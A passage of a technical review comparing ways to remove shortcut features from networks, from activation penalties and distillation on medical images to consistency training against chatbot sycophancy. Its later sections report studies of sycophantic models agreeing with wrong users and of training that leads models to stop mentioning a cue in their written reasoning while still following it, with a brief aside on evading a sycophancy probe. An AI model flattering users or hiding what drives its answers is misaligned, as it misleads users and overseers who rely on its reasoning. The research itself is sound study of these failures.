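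Penalties do work when they are much heavier on *S* than on the other features. *Causal effect regularisation* estimates how much changing each feature would change the outcome, and sets larger penalties on features with smaller estimated effects. A shortcut with an estimated effect near zero therefore loses nearly all its weight. An inaccurate estimate can make the model rely on the wrong feature.

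### What happened in the experiments

In the synthetic experiments, the outcome was:

Y = 4C₁ − 0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂

When the shortcut was a mixture of the named features *C₁* and *C₂*, every penalty worked. The penalties did not apply to these features, so the model could use them instead of the shortcut.

In another version, the shortcut was −0.5*C₂* + *U₁* + 2*U₂*, so the outcome was exactly 4*C₁* + *S*. Using the unnamed core features adds 1 + 2 = 3 to the L1 penalty, while using the shortcut adds about 2.3 once it is scaled to the same variance as the other features. As expected, the L1 penalty moved the weight to the shortcut and pushed the weights on *U₁* and *U₂* to nearly zero. Causal effect regularisation still worked, but Hong et al. had set the shortcut's effect to 0.001 and every other feature's to 1, so they had already specified which feature to penalise.

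They also varied the correlation between the shortcut and an unnamed core feature. The table gives the mean squared error on test data in which the shortcut was random. Training error was close to zero throughout.

| Correlation in training | No penalty | L1 | L2 | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 0.00 |
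| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 0.00 |

At a correlation of only 0.15, the L2 penalty was already worse than no penalty. At 0.41, its error was six times as large.

Results on real data varied. On coloured digits, where colour always matched the label in training and was reversed in the test, raising the penalty strength from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the AUC by nearly 0.9. On MNLI sentence pairs, where negation words were the shortcut, strengths above 0.01 reduced reliance on the shortcut but also made predictions worse. Hong et al. attribute the difference partly to correlations between the shortcut and the core features, and partly to the named features being enough to recognise digits but not to compare sentences.

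The penalties also worked poorly on a neural network in the easiest synthetic case, where they had all worked on a linear model. They applied only to the network's first layer, so later layers may have amplified a signal that the first layer had shrunk.

### Which methods escape the objection?

Hong et al.'s argument is strongest against penalties that cannot distinguish *U* from *S*. A penalty along a concept direction uses shortcut labels, so it can avoid penalising unnamed core features, much as causal effect regularisation can when its estimate is correct. The Targeted Activation Penalty has the same advantage when its mask is accurate.

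How well a concept direction avoids this problem depends on how accurate it is. Suppose the estimated direction in the toy example leans towards the core feature. Under a very strong penalty, the model still follows the core feature if the cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions is above 0.78. Below that, it follows the shortcut. At 0.6, for example, the weights become −0.83 for *c* and 1.10 for *s*. Dreyer and colleagues' covariance directions would be above this threshold, but their classifier directions would be below it. The toy example is a worst case, though, because all of the error points towards the core feature. In a real layer, much of the error may fall on activations that don't matter.

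The objection applies more strongly to projection than to a penalty, because projection has no λ to limit the damage when directions overlap. Sparse autoencoders reduce the risk if they give the shortcut its own units, as they seem to have done for ResNet50 on skin lesions. Distance correlation has a similar problem whenever the disease and the confounder are strongly correlated, but rebalancing largely solves it.

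All of these methods act only on shortcuts that someone has labelled, and Müller and Berens warn that a network may switch to an unlabelled one. Penalising every unlabelled feature to prevent this would again treat *U* and *S* alike, so Hong et al.'s objection would apply in full.

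## Which removes shortcuts better when both start from the same clean data?

A teacher trained on a small clean dataset can support either remedy. In distillation, a student learns to match the teacher's predictions or activations. Alternatively, the teacher can be used to identify which parts of each image to ignore, and an activation penalty can then suppress them. Zhang and colleagues compared these options in an appendix to their 2023 paper on the Targeted Activation Penalty (TAP). Their comparison still appears to be the only direct one.

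Each teacher was trained on a clean 10% or 1% of the training images (for the chest X-rays, 1% is about 50 images). The students were trained on the remaining images, all of which had a shortcut added. The teacher for all the X-ray students was a ResNet-18.

### How a teacher makes a mask

The masks come from the teacher's input gradients. For every training image, the team took the size of these gradients and scaled them to lie between 0 and 1. The mask marks the pixels where the scaled gradient *E* is below a threshold *τ*:

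M_ij = 1 if E_ij < τ, and 0 otherwise

Training on clean X-rays doesn't reward a teacher for using a text tag, so the teacher's gradients should be small there and the mask should cover the tag. But the mask also covers any part of the lungs where the gradients are small, whether or not that part matters for the diagnosis.

The team measured the masks' accuracy by *recall*, the share of the tag that the mask covers, and *precision*, the share of the mask that lies on the tag. A random mask would score about 1.9% on both. The teachers' masks scored higher but were far from exact. Raising *τ* made the masks cover more of the tag but also more of the useful image. Masks from the 1% teacher were almost as accurate as those from the 10% teacher.

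### Four ways to use the same teacher

The comparison included TAP with these masks (at *τ* = 0.01), output distillation and two other kinds of distillation, *attention transfer* and *Jacobian transfer*. Attention transfer usually adds up the squared activations at each position of a layer, scales the resulting map to a standard size and penalises differences between the student's map and the teacher's. Jacobian transfer trains the student to match the teacher's input gradients, which is slow because it requires second derivatives.

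The table gives the F-scores on chest X-rays after the tags were swapped. Without a remedy, the three networks scored 0.426, 0.711 and 0.717. The 10% teacher scored 0.869 and the 1% teacher 0.668.

| Method | DenseNet-121, 10% teacher | ResNet-18, 10% teacher | VGG-16, 10% teacher | DenseNet-121, 1% teacher | ResNet-18, 1% teacher | VGG-16, 1% teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP with the teacher's masks | 0.934 | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.935 | 0.898 | 0.904 |
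| Attention transfer | 0.892 | 0.903 | 0.909 | 0.902 | 0.904 | 0.895 |
| Output distillation | 0.892 | 0.718 | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.716 | 0.725 |
| Jacobian transfer | 0.421 | 0.734 | 0.719 | 0.375 | 0.731 | 0.719 |

With the 10% teacher, output distillation came close to TAP on VGG-16 and fell 0.042 short of it on DenseNet-121. Cutting the clean set to 1% hardly affected TAP, but output distillation dropped by about 0.2 on DenseNet-121 and 0.17 on VGG-16. Attention transfer matched TAP on ResNet-18 and VGG-16 with either teacher and was slightly worse on DenseNet-121. Jacobian transfer did about as badly as no remedy.

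### Why a weak teacher harms output distillation more

The scores on familiar tags show that output distillation with the 1% teacher failed in two different ways. DenseNet-121 scored 0.706 with familiar tags and 0.695 with swapped ones, so it hardly used the tags but had become nearly as inaccurate as its teacher. ResNet-18 scored 0.985 and 0.716, so it had largely learned the tags instead of matching the teacher.

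The blended target from the section on distillation helps explain this. Suppose the teacher wrongly gives a sick patient a 90% probability of being healthy. If the teacher has more than 5/9 of the weight, the blended target favours "healthy", and the student learns the mistake. If the teacher has less weight, the target favours "sick", but the tag on that X-ray also indicates "sick", so the student can use the tag to fit the target. No choice of weight both corrects the teacher's mistake and discourages the shortcut on the same image.

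With a mask, the student learns from all the labels at full weight, and the teacher's diagnosis doesn't enter the loss. A teacher can be bad at recognising pneumonia and still have small gradients at the tag, so students trained with masks from a teacher that scored 0.668 could reach 0.898 to 0.935. The 1% teachers' scores also varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.165), while those of the DenseNet-121 students trained with their masks varied much less (0.013).

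Attention transfer is a form of distillation, but it has the same advantage because the student copies where the teacher responds in the image rather than what it predicts. The last block of a ResNet-18 trained on clean chest X-rays responds only weakly to the tag, so a student with a similar attention map in that block should too. This suggests that what the student copies matters more than whether the method is classed as distillation or a penalty.

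A distilled student doesn't always repeat its teacher's errors. On the digits with grey patches, the 1% teacher classified 88.8% of the permuted images correctly, and its distilled student 92.9%. The student was also trained on the labels of a much larger dataset, and it may have averaged out some of the teacher's less consistent mistakes. TAP reached 96.5% with the same teacher. With the 10% teacher, the two methods were nearly equal, at 96.8% for distillation and 96.6% for TAP.

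Attention transfer did much worse on the digits. It scored 85.1% with the 10% teacher and 82.2% with the 1% teacher, compared with 81.9% for an untreated network. The network has only two convolutional layers, and even a clean teacher's early layers probably respond to the edges of the patch, so matching the teacher's attention maps wouldn't suppress the student's response to the patch.

### How much does the accuracy of the mask matter?

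On the digits, TAP scored 96.1% with random masks, almost the same as with masks from a teacher, so this result provides little evidence that the teacher located the shortcut.

The chest X-rays give stronger evidence. With random masks, DenseNet-121 scored 0.302 and ResNet-18 scored 0.666, no better than without a remedy. VGG-16 was an exception. It scored 0.717 without a remedy, 0.875 with random masks and 0.906 with the 10% teacher's masks, so most of its improvement didn't depend on accurate masks and may have come from penalising activations in general.

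The older penalties gained much less from the teacher's masks. With masks from the 10% teacher, the gradient penalty scored between 0.348 and 0.805, depending on the network, and the influence penalty between 0.719 and 0.815. The advantage over output distillation is therefore specific to TAP rather than common to penalties in general.

### Knee X-rays, where the masks fall short

Grading arthritis from knee X-rays was much harder. The next table shows the average error, in grades, after the team reassigned the tags at random. With exact masks, TAP's average error ranged from 0.587 to 0.623.

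| Method | DenseNet-121, 10% teacher | ResNet-18, 10% teacher | VGG-16, 10% teacher | DenseNet-121, 1% teacher | ResNet-18, 1% teacher | VGG-16, 1% teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP with the teacher's masks | 0.745 | 1.009 | 0.889 | 0.776 | 1.153 | 0.890 |
| Attention transfer | 1.005 | 0.882 | 1.148 | 1.037 | 0.927 | 1.177 |
| Output distillation | 1.038 | 1.039 | 1.022 | 1.223 | 1.220 | 1.233 |
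| Jacobian transfer | 1.780 | 1.965 | 2.151 | 1.607 | 2.198 | 2.153 |

TAP had the lowest error on DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, but only the DenseNet-121 result is good. With TAP, VGG-16 had an error of 0.198 with familiar tags and 0.889 with random ones, so it still relied heavily on the tags. ResNet-18 had errors of 1.000 and 1.009, so it didn't rely on the tags but had learned little about arthritis. ResNet-18 learned more with attention transfer, with errors of 0.528 and 0.882, but still used the tags.

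Students trained by output distillation again performed about as well as their teachers. The 10% teacher had an error of 1.026, and its students had errors of 1.022 to 1.039. The 1% teacher had an error of 1.226, and its students' errors were about the same.

Enlarging the masks by raising *τ* from 0.01 to 0.1 with the 10% teacher increased DenseNet-121's error on random tags from 0.758 (0.745 in another of the paper's tables) to 1.054, while its error on familiar tags stayed near 0.6. The network therefore relied on the tags more, even though the masks covered more of them. This fits the earlier two-feature example, in which a penalty that also affects the core feature needs a larger λ and eventually stops working at any strength. The paper lists only one λ for all three thresholds, so tuning λ separately for each might have helped.

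It is unclear why the 1% teacher's masks worked so well for DenseNet-121. They gave it an error of 0.776, close to the 0.745 from the 10% teacher's masks. Some ResNet-18 students had an error of 1.245 in all five runs, which suggests that they gave every knee the same grade, and the 1% teacher's own error was hardly better at 1.226.

The useful information in these masks may therefore have little to do with arthritis. The tags are in the corners of the image, away from the joint, so a fixed mask over the corners might have worked just as well without any clean data. Zhang and colleagues tested random masks but not a fixed corner mask.

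### A clean teacher against a penalty on confidence

Boland and colleagues compared their clean teacher with a different kind of penalty. It needs neither a teacher nor a mask, because it discourages confident predictions at every probe. If a probe gives one of two labels a probability of *p*, the penalty is its divergence from a fifty-fifty prediction:

penalty = log 2 + *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

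The penalty is 0 at *p* = 0.5, 0.08 at *p* = 0.7 and 0.64 at *p* = 0.99, so it penalizes cautious predictions only slightly. It might suppress shortcuts because they tend to make a network confident at an earlier layer than difficult signs of disease do.

The table shows results at 100% prevalence. The gap is again the difference in true positive rate. Some gaps differ by up to 0.004 from those given earlier because the paper's tables report slightly different values.

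| Images and shortcut | AUC, clean teacher | AUC, confidence penalty | Gap, clean teacher | Gap, confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, noise | 0.689 | 0.635 | 0.377 | 0.351 |
| X-rays, fixed square | 0.747 | 0.677 | 0.079 | 0.109 |
| X-rays, moving square | 0.763 | 0.673 | 0.034 | 0.140 |
| Skin, noise | 0.775 | 0.753 | 0.068 | 0.036 |
| Skin, fixed square | 0.777 | 0.731 | 0.038 | 0.070 |
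| Skin, moving square | 0.807 | 0.696 | 0.070 | 0.197 |

The teacher gave a higher AUC in all six cases and a smaller gap in the four with squares. The penalty gave a smaller gap in both cases with noise, although these differences are within the variation between runs. Noise was also the shortcut that made the earliest layers most overconfident, so this penalty should work best against it.

The two methods started from different data. The teacher had a clean fifth of the images, while the penalty used no clean training images. The penalty did surprisingly well without them, given that ordinary training left gaps of 0.777 to 1.000. Its lower AUC is unsurprising, because it discourages confidence based on the disease as much as confidence based on the shortcut. The experiment shows that a clean teacher provides a benefit beyond that of discouraging confidence in general, but it does not show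 that distillation beats a penalty aimed at the shortcut.

### How fair were the comparisons?

Zhang and colleagues used more special data than the "1%" in their comparison suggests. They chose every λ with permuted validation images, which made up another 10% of the training data. For the chest X-rays, that is about 520 labelled images, ten times as many as the 1% teacher learned from. All the methods benefited, but someone with only 50 clean X-rays could not repeat the procedure.

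The weights the paper reports for output distillation are also odd. On the chest X-rays, λ, the weight on the teacher, was 0.0001 for DenseNet-121 and 10,000 for ResNet-18. The DenseNet-121 student should therefore behave like an untreated network and the ResNet-18 student should copy the teacher, but the results were the other way round. Swapping the two values would resolve the contradiction, so this may be a reporting error.

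Even then, ResNet-18's score of 0.718 with the 10% teacher would be hard to explain. A student that simply copied this teacher would have scored about 0.869, so a search for the best λ should have found a higher score. Output distillation could probably do better here than 0.718. The problem matters less for the 1% teacher, because copying it would give only about 0.67.

On the chest X-rays, Jacobian transfer had a weight between a billionth and a thousandth. At the low end, the method was effectively switched off, which explains why the students behaved like untreated networks.

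The appendix also leaves out the strongest forms of distillation, such as SubDistill and the layer-wise method of Boland and colleagues. Nobody appears to have compared either with TAP. Attention transfer is the closest method in the appendix, but its success there may not carry over to other tasks. When Chormai and colleagues put a misleading digit on every bird photograph, their attention-transfer students scored only 24% to 52%.

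The more recent *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* can't settle the question either, because its method uses distillation and a penalty together.

The choice of shortcut probably favoured TAP. The tags were ideal for a mask because they were small and away from the disease, and the team did not test teacher-made masks on shortcuts that cover the whole image. A mask could not have isolated the noise in Boland and colleagues' experiments, but their clean teacher greatly reduced the noise's effect in skin lesion images and partly reduced it in X-rays.

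### Retraining only the last layer

Neither study tested deep feature reweighting, a simpler way to use the clean data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) describe it in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They train a network in the ordinary way on the biased data, freeze everything except the last layer, and retrain that layer on a small dataset in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label. Retraining the layer takes minutes because it only fits a linear classifier to fixed activations.

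It works only if ordinary training has left the core feature in the activations. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds that varied in how common the shortcut was, then tested it on images with the usual backgrounds and with plain grey ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Prevalence in training | Usual backgrounds | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
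| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background recognised birds almost perfectly once the background was removed. It had learned the core feature but gave the background too much weight. Its ImageNet pretraining probably helped.

A harder test used stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy handwritten digit as the shortcut and no pre-training. At 100% prevalence, worst-group accuracy was 0%. The team then used balanced data to fit a linear classifier to the network's activations. The classifier recovered the core feature well when the other picture was a second digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a car or a truck. At 99% and 95% prevalence, the classifier recovered the core feature well in all three cases. So retraining the last layer can fail when the shortcut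 is perfectly reliable and much simpler than the core feature.

Networks sometimes discard core features before the last layer, a related weakness that Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point to in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They retrained a classifier on features selected from all layers and report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

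The type of clean data matters too. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the retraining set as balanced across groups, so for the chest X-rays it would include healthy and sick patients with each tag. A teacher's clean set has no tags. In the two-feature example, a set without tags is enough if the shortcut's weight starts at zero, because the weight stays there. In a real network, one activation may respond to both the tag and the disease, and images without tags can't show that it responds to the tag.

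Fifty images may also be too few. In Ahsan and colleagues' experiments, retraining the last layer on 100 balanced images helped a ResNet50 on Waterbirds but made it worse on skin lesions. Cheng and colleagues included last-layer retraining among the methods they distilled but did not compare it with an activation penalty.

The untreated networks' scores on images without the shortcut give a rough idea of where retraining the last layer could compete with TAP. On chest X-rays without tags, Zhang and colleagues' untreated networks had F-scores of 0.889 to 0.919, compared with 0.914 to 0.949 for networks trained on clean data. The untreated networks had evidently learned to recognise pneumonia, so retraining their last layer might work about as well as TAP. On knee images without tags, the untreated networks had errors of 1.059 to 1.763, and two of the three did worse than the students that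 seem to have given every knee the same grade. The core feature may be missing from these networks' activations, or the old last layer may be using it badly.

The results on Boland and colleagues' X-rays are similarly split. After ordinary training with the moving square, the AUC on clean images was 0.704, not far below the 0.754 of a network trained on clean data. After training with noise, it was 0.491, no better than guessing. Last-layer retraining therefore looks promising for the moving square but doubtful for noise.

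## Does the comparison come out the same in language models?

Chatbots often agree with a user who is wrong, a habit that researchers call *sycophancy*. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I like answer A, but what do you think?" and then asks what 2 + 2 is, where answer A is 5 and answer B is 4. If a model answers B when given only the question but A when the user also states a preference, the preference is acting as a shortcut feature. The question is the core feature.

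This shortcut probably comes partly from how developers train chatbots. People compare pairs of responses, a second network called a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to score highly on it. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) suggests that people often prefer responses that agree with them. Agreement would then predict a high score even when the answer is wrong.

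Language models can also learn planted shortcuts. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on data containing such shortcuts. For example, correct answers about a document tended to contain an irrelevant date. Accuracy often fell when the shortcut appeared in 90% of the training examples instead of 10%, but accuracy stayed level or rose slightly on some arithmetic tasks.

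Sycophancy is easier to study than reliance on chest drains in one respect, because a researcher can delete the user's opinion and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. The same model, answering the prompt without the opinion, can then act as the clean teacher, so nobody has to collect a clean training set or train a second network. Bassi and colleagues did something similar with images, giving the teacher cleaned versions and the student the originals.

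### Matching the clean answer or the clean activations

Irpan and colleagues compared two forms of *consistency training*, which trains a model to behave the same way with and without the cue. The first, which this section calls output training, comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues, who named it bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). The model first answers the clean prompt. Fine-tuning then makes it more likely to give the same answer to the prompt with the cue:

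loss = −Σ_t log p(y_t | prompt with cue, earlier words of the answer)

Here *y_t* is token *t* of the clean answer, where a *token* is a word or piece of a word. This is close to output distillation, except that the student learns from the tokens the teacher produced rather than the teacher's probabilities.

The second method, activation consistency training (ACT), penalises the squared distance between the activations on the two prompts:

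loss = average over *t* and *l* of ‖h_tl(prompt with cue) − h⁰_tl(clean prompt)‖²

*h_tl* is the list of activations at token *t* after layer *l* in the model being trained, and *h⁰_tl* is the corresponding list in the original model, which stays fixed.

The average covers only the tokens that both prompts end with. In the example, these are the tokens of the sum and its two answer options. The cue's tokens have no counterpart in the clean prompt, so they can't be matched. Tokens before the cue don't need matching because the cue can't affect them. In these models, the activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones. When Irpan and colleagues tried matching the activations at every position, training became unstable.

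A drawback of this restriction is that when the user's opinion comes at the end of the prompt, the shared ending is only the few formatting tokens that close every prompt.

### A penalty that is also layer-wise distillation

The penalties in earlier sections needed a mask or a concept direction to identify the shortcut, but activation training doesn't. If the cue shifts a list of activations from *h* to *h* + *d*, the loss is ‖*d*‖², whatever the direction of *d*. The method doesn't require estimating this direction, so a bad estimate can't make it fail. But it also penalises harmless traces of the cue, such as a record that the user has expressed an opinion.

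This penalty's target is a teacher's activations instead of zero, so it is also a form of layer-wise distillation. It avoids two weaknesses of matching raw activations described earlier. The teacher never receives the cue, so it can't pass on a response to the cue. The teacher's and student's layers are also the same size, so the method doesn't need an adapter, which could hide a mismatch between their activations.

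### How well the two methods work

Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether clean activations would reduce sycophancy. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on clean prompts containing multiple-choice questions from MMLU and saved its activations. They then ran it on the same prompts with a cue suggesting a wrong answer, and overwrote its activations with the saved ones. Without overwriting, the model avoided sycophancy 49% of the time. Overwriting one layer in the middle of the network raised this to 65%, and overwriting all layers raised it to 86%.

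That 86% is about the highest this model could reach. It answers only 61% of clean questions correctly. If its errors are spread evenly across the three wrong options, it would pick the suggested one 13% of the time even without a cue, so the maximum is about 87%.

The table shows how often each model avoided sycophancy after training, in per cent, with its accuracy on clean MMLU questions in brackets.

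| Model | Untreated | Output training | Activation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 (61.0) | 61.7 (61.6) | 64.0 (58.6) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 (76.9) | 80.0 (78.7) | 82.4 (77.7) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 (65.9) | 74.0 (66.0) | 73.3 (66.5) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 (81.4) | 79.5 (82.3) | 80.1 (83.3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 (90.3) | 89.2 (89.1) | 86.7 (87.8) |

The two methods were within 2.5 points of each other on every model. On the Gemma models, each closed between a third and just over half of the gap to the ceiling. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model, activation training's gain of 0.7 points was within the margin of error. Activation training on Gemma 2 2B fell far short of the 86% that overwriting achieved, so it reproduced only part of the effect of clean activations. Output training did better on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's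 safety training.

Output methods did much worse than this in most of the image experiments, probably because the shortcut usually pointed to the same answer as the teacher. Here the cue points to a wrong answer, so it conflicts with the teacher whenever the teacher is right.

### When the teacher is weak or already sycophantic

Irpan and colleagues also tried a different teacher, fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older and weaker model. Gemini's MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it became more sycophantic, avoiding the suggested answer 81.4% of the time instead of 86.0%. The weak teachers in Zhang and colleagues' X-ray experiments similarly harmed output distillation.

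A model is a good teacher for itself only if it behaves well without the cue. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied consistency training to models they had deliberately given various bad habits. Training suppressed some habits but amplified others, especially sycophancy. They recommend reducing sycophancy by other means before using consistency training. Naturally sycophantic models might respond differently from models made sycophantic on purpose.

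### Later studies change the ranking

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on five models with 4 to 27 billion weights: output training, activation training, matching activations inside each layer's feed-forward block, and matching *attention*, which determines how much each token draws on each earlier one.

The cue's effect is how much more often a model chose the suggested answer with the cue than without it. The first two columns of figures give the effect after training as a fraction of the effect before, so 0 means the cue no longer has an effect. The last column shows how often a model agreed with the user on a separate set of questions, where 0.50 would mean no sycophancy. All figures are averages over the five models.

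| Method | Held-out prompts | MMLU | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Output training | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Activation training | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Feed-forward matching | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Attention matching | 0.019 | 0.085 | 0.84 |

On the first two tests, all three internal methods did far better than output training. No method did well on the third. Output training had the lowest average agreement rate on that test, but only because Gemma 3 27B's rate fell from 92% to 46%. The other four models still agreed at least 83% of the time.

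These results are hard to reconcile with those of Irpan and colleagues, who had found no such difference. Both teams used Gemma 3 4B. In Irpan and colleagues' study, output training raised the model's rate of avoiding sycophancy by 12 points. In Gautam and colleagues' later study, output training barely changed the cue's effect on MMLU, which went from 0.520 to 0.524. Tuning may explain the conflict. Irpan and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each method, while Gautam and colleagues trained every method for one pass through the same 4,000 prompts. Training settings that work for an activation loss may be too weak for an output loss.

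Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, support this explanation. They tuned the learning rate of each method on two models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. On Gemma, output training removed at least three quarters of the trained cue's effect, while activation training and attention matching removed about half. On Llama, output training removed the least. They also tested a version of output training that computes the loss only on the answer, and tuning led them to a learning rate ten times higher for it. On Gemma, this version made the model more resistant to new types of cue than any other method did. The ranking therefore depends on the model and the settings, and neither output training nor activation training is reliably better against sycophancy.

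Output training has also improved. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, no longer train the model on fixed answers. The model writes its own answer to the prompt with the cue, and the original model, given the clean prompt, supplies a probability for each word of it. Training reduces:

log p(word | student, prompt with cue) − log p(word | teacher, clean prompt)

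The model therefore gets feedback on its own mistakes. After this training, three models gave the suggested wrong answer 8.1% of the time on average, compared with 11.2% after standard output training and 15.4% without training. Standard training also lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three general tests by 15 to 35 points, while the new version lowered them by about 7 at most. Han and colleagues did not include activation training in their comparison.

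Activation training's weakness is clearer when there is no short cue to delete. In another of Gautam and colleagues' tests, a user rejected every answer for 20 turns, and Gemma 3 27B's responses increasingly resembled those of a distressed person. On everyday requests, 62% of the untreated model's final responses showed strong frustration. Output training reduced this to 0%, but activation training raised it to 90%. The clean prompt contained only the original request, so activation training had no clean activations to match for most of the conversation.

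### Do the methods learn different solutions?

Irpan and colleagues looked for a difference between the methods by tracking both losses while they trained Gemma 3 4B. Both methods reduced sycophancy, but neither did what the other was designed to do. Output training increased the distance between the activations on the two prompts, and activation training hardly lowered the output loss.

Gautam and colleagues measured the average change that each method made to the same model's activations. In a middle layer, the three internal methods changed the activations in similar directions, with cosine similarities of about 0.75 to 0.79. Output training changed them in an unrelated direction in that layer and in a partly opposed direction in a deeper one. Copying activations from a single late layer of the activation-trained model into the original model corrected 78% of the original's answers on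 questions that only the trained model got right.

The result for output training is weaker than it looks. If the analysis used the same trained models as the main comparison, output training had barely reduced sycophancy in this model. A method that fails to reduce sycophancy could easily change the activations in a different direction from one that succeeds.

Gupta and colleagues studied *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another. They had earlier found a small group of heads that carry a cue to the answer. After each of the four kinds of training, they reset these heads to their values on the clean prompt. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that the cue still caused, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The trained models therefore still carried the cue through the same heads.

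They then copied groups of layers from the trained models into the originals. For activation training on both models, and for output training on Gemma, most of the improvement came from layers before these heads. For output training on Llama, copying the layers after the heads reproduced about a quarter of the improvement. The two methods may therefore work in much the same way in Gemma but somewhat differently in Llama.

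### Correct cues and cues in new places

Unlike a hospital tag, a user's opinion is sometimes good evidence, so a model should ideally resist a wrong suggestion and still accept a correct one. Gupta and colleagues tested this on questions that the models got wrong without a cue. Before training, the models followed both correct and wrong suggestions on more than half of these questions. Training reduced both rates by about the same amount, and the reductions differed by between −2 and +7 percentage points.

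This follows from the losses, which are lowest when the cue has no effect. The training data didn't encourage selectivity either, because the cue carried almost no information about the correct answer. It was wrong in about 80% of the questions, and a random cue would be wrong in 75% of questions with four options. When Gupta and colleagues used the correct labels to choose better training answers, the models kept more of their response to correct cues but resisted wrong ones less.

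The improvement also depended on where the cue appeared. Every training cue came before the question. In a comparison of equally strong cues, activation training on Llama removed 82% of the effect of wrong cues placed before the answer options but only 17% of the effect of those placed after them. It removed less than a tenth of the effect on either model when the cue came at the end of the prompt. Output training with cues in varied positions worked better for cues at the end, but on Llama it halved the improvement for cues at the start.

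Two other results show that a test of sycophancy can mislead. One method left Gemma answering "D" to 54% of questions that contained no cue. A model that favours D will rarely follow a cue towards A, B or C, so it looks robust, as would a network that gives every patient the same diagnosis. Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma on its own clean answers, with no cue in the prompts, and got two thirds of the improvement that output training gave. Much of the improvement from output training on Gemma may therefore have little to do with the cue. On Llama, the same control made the model follow cues more.

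### A hidden bias instead of a removed one

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes "the user thinks it is B, so B is probably right", a reader can see that the user's opinion influenced the answer. Output training discourages such statements, because the clean answers the model learns to copy never mention a cue. A model could learn to stop mentioning the cue while still following it.

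Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found evidence that this happens. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on prompts containing an argument for a wrong answer, then tested them on this cue and five others. They looked only at questions where adding the cue had switched the model's answer to the suggested one, and counted how often the response mentioned the cue. After output training, both models mentioned the trained cue much less often, and on average the new cues too. Training on clean prompts alone did not have this effect.

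Selection is a poor explanation for the drop in mentions on gpt-oss-20b. Training could in principle cause such a drop by fixing the cases where the model openly follows the cue and leaving those where it was already silent. But output training removed few cases on gpt-oss-20b, since it did not significantly reduce the average effect of the new cues, and mentions still became rarer.

Imran and colleagues' alternative is *rate matching*, the method that left Gemma favouring "D" in Gupta and colleagues' tests. It looks only at how often the model gives the suggested answer. For each question, the model writes 128 responses with the cue and 128 without it. Each response with the cue then gets a reward:

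reward = −(p − p_clean) × (T − p)

Here *p* is the share of responses with the cue that give the suggested answer, and *p_clean* is the same share without the cue. *T* is 1 if the response gives the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose *p* is 40% and *p_clean* is 5%. A response with the suggested answer gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response gets +0.14. Training makes responses with higher rewards more likely until *p* and *p_clean* match. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so mentioning the cue there doesn't directly lower it.

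Rate matching reduced the effect of the new cues as much as output training did on Llama, and more than it did on gpt-oss-20b. It didn't significantly reduce mentions of any new cue, although gpt-oss-20b mentioned the trained cue less. It needed 64 training questions, compared with 2,048 for output training, but far more computation per question.

Imran and colleagues argue, but did not test, that activation training could hide a bias too, since it also removes traces of the cue that the model needs to mention it. The same concern applies to Han and colleagues' method, because a teacher that never received the cue would give a very low probability to words that mention it.

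### Penalising a probe's score

A third approach penalises the output of a probe that detects sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman attach the probe to the reward model. They train it on labelled examples to give sycophantic responses a positive score *S* and other responses a negative one, then subtract this score from the original reward *R*:

adjusted reward = R − λ × S

They tested this on feedback about poems. Some users had said they liked the poem, and others had said they disliked it. A chatbot wrote up to 32 comments on each poem, and the team kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more comments made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely with the original reward, but less closely with the adjusted one.

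Like the earlier penalty on a concept direction, this one needs labelled examples of the shortcut but no clean reference. The test was mild, because the team selected among finished responses and never changed the chatbot's weights, so the chatbot could not learn to evade the probe.

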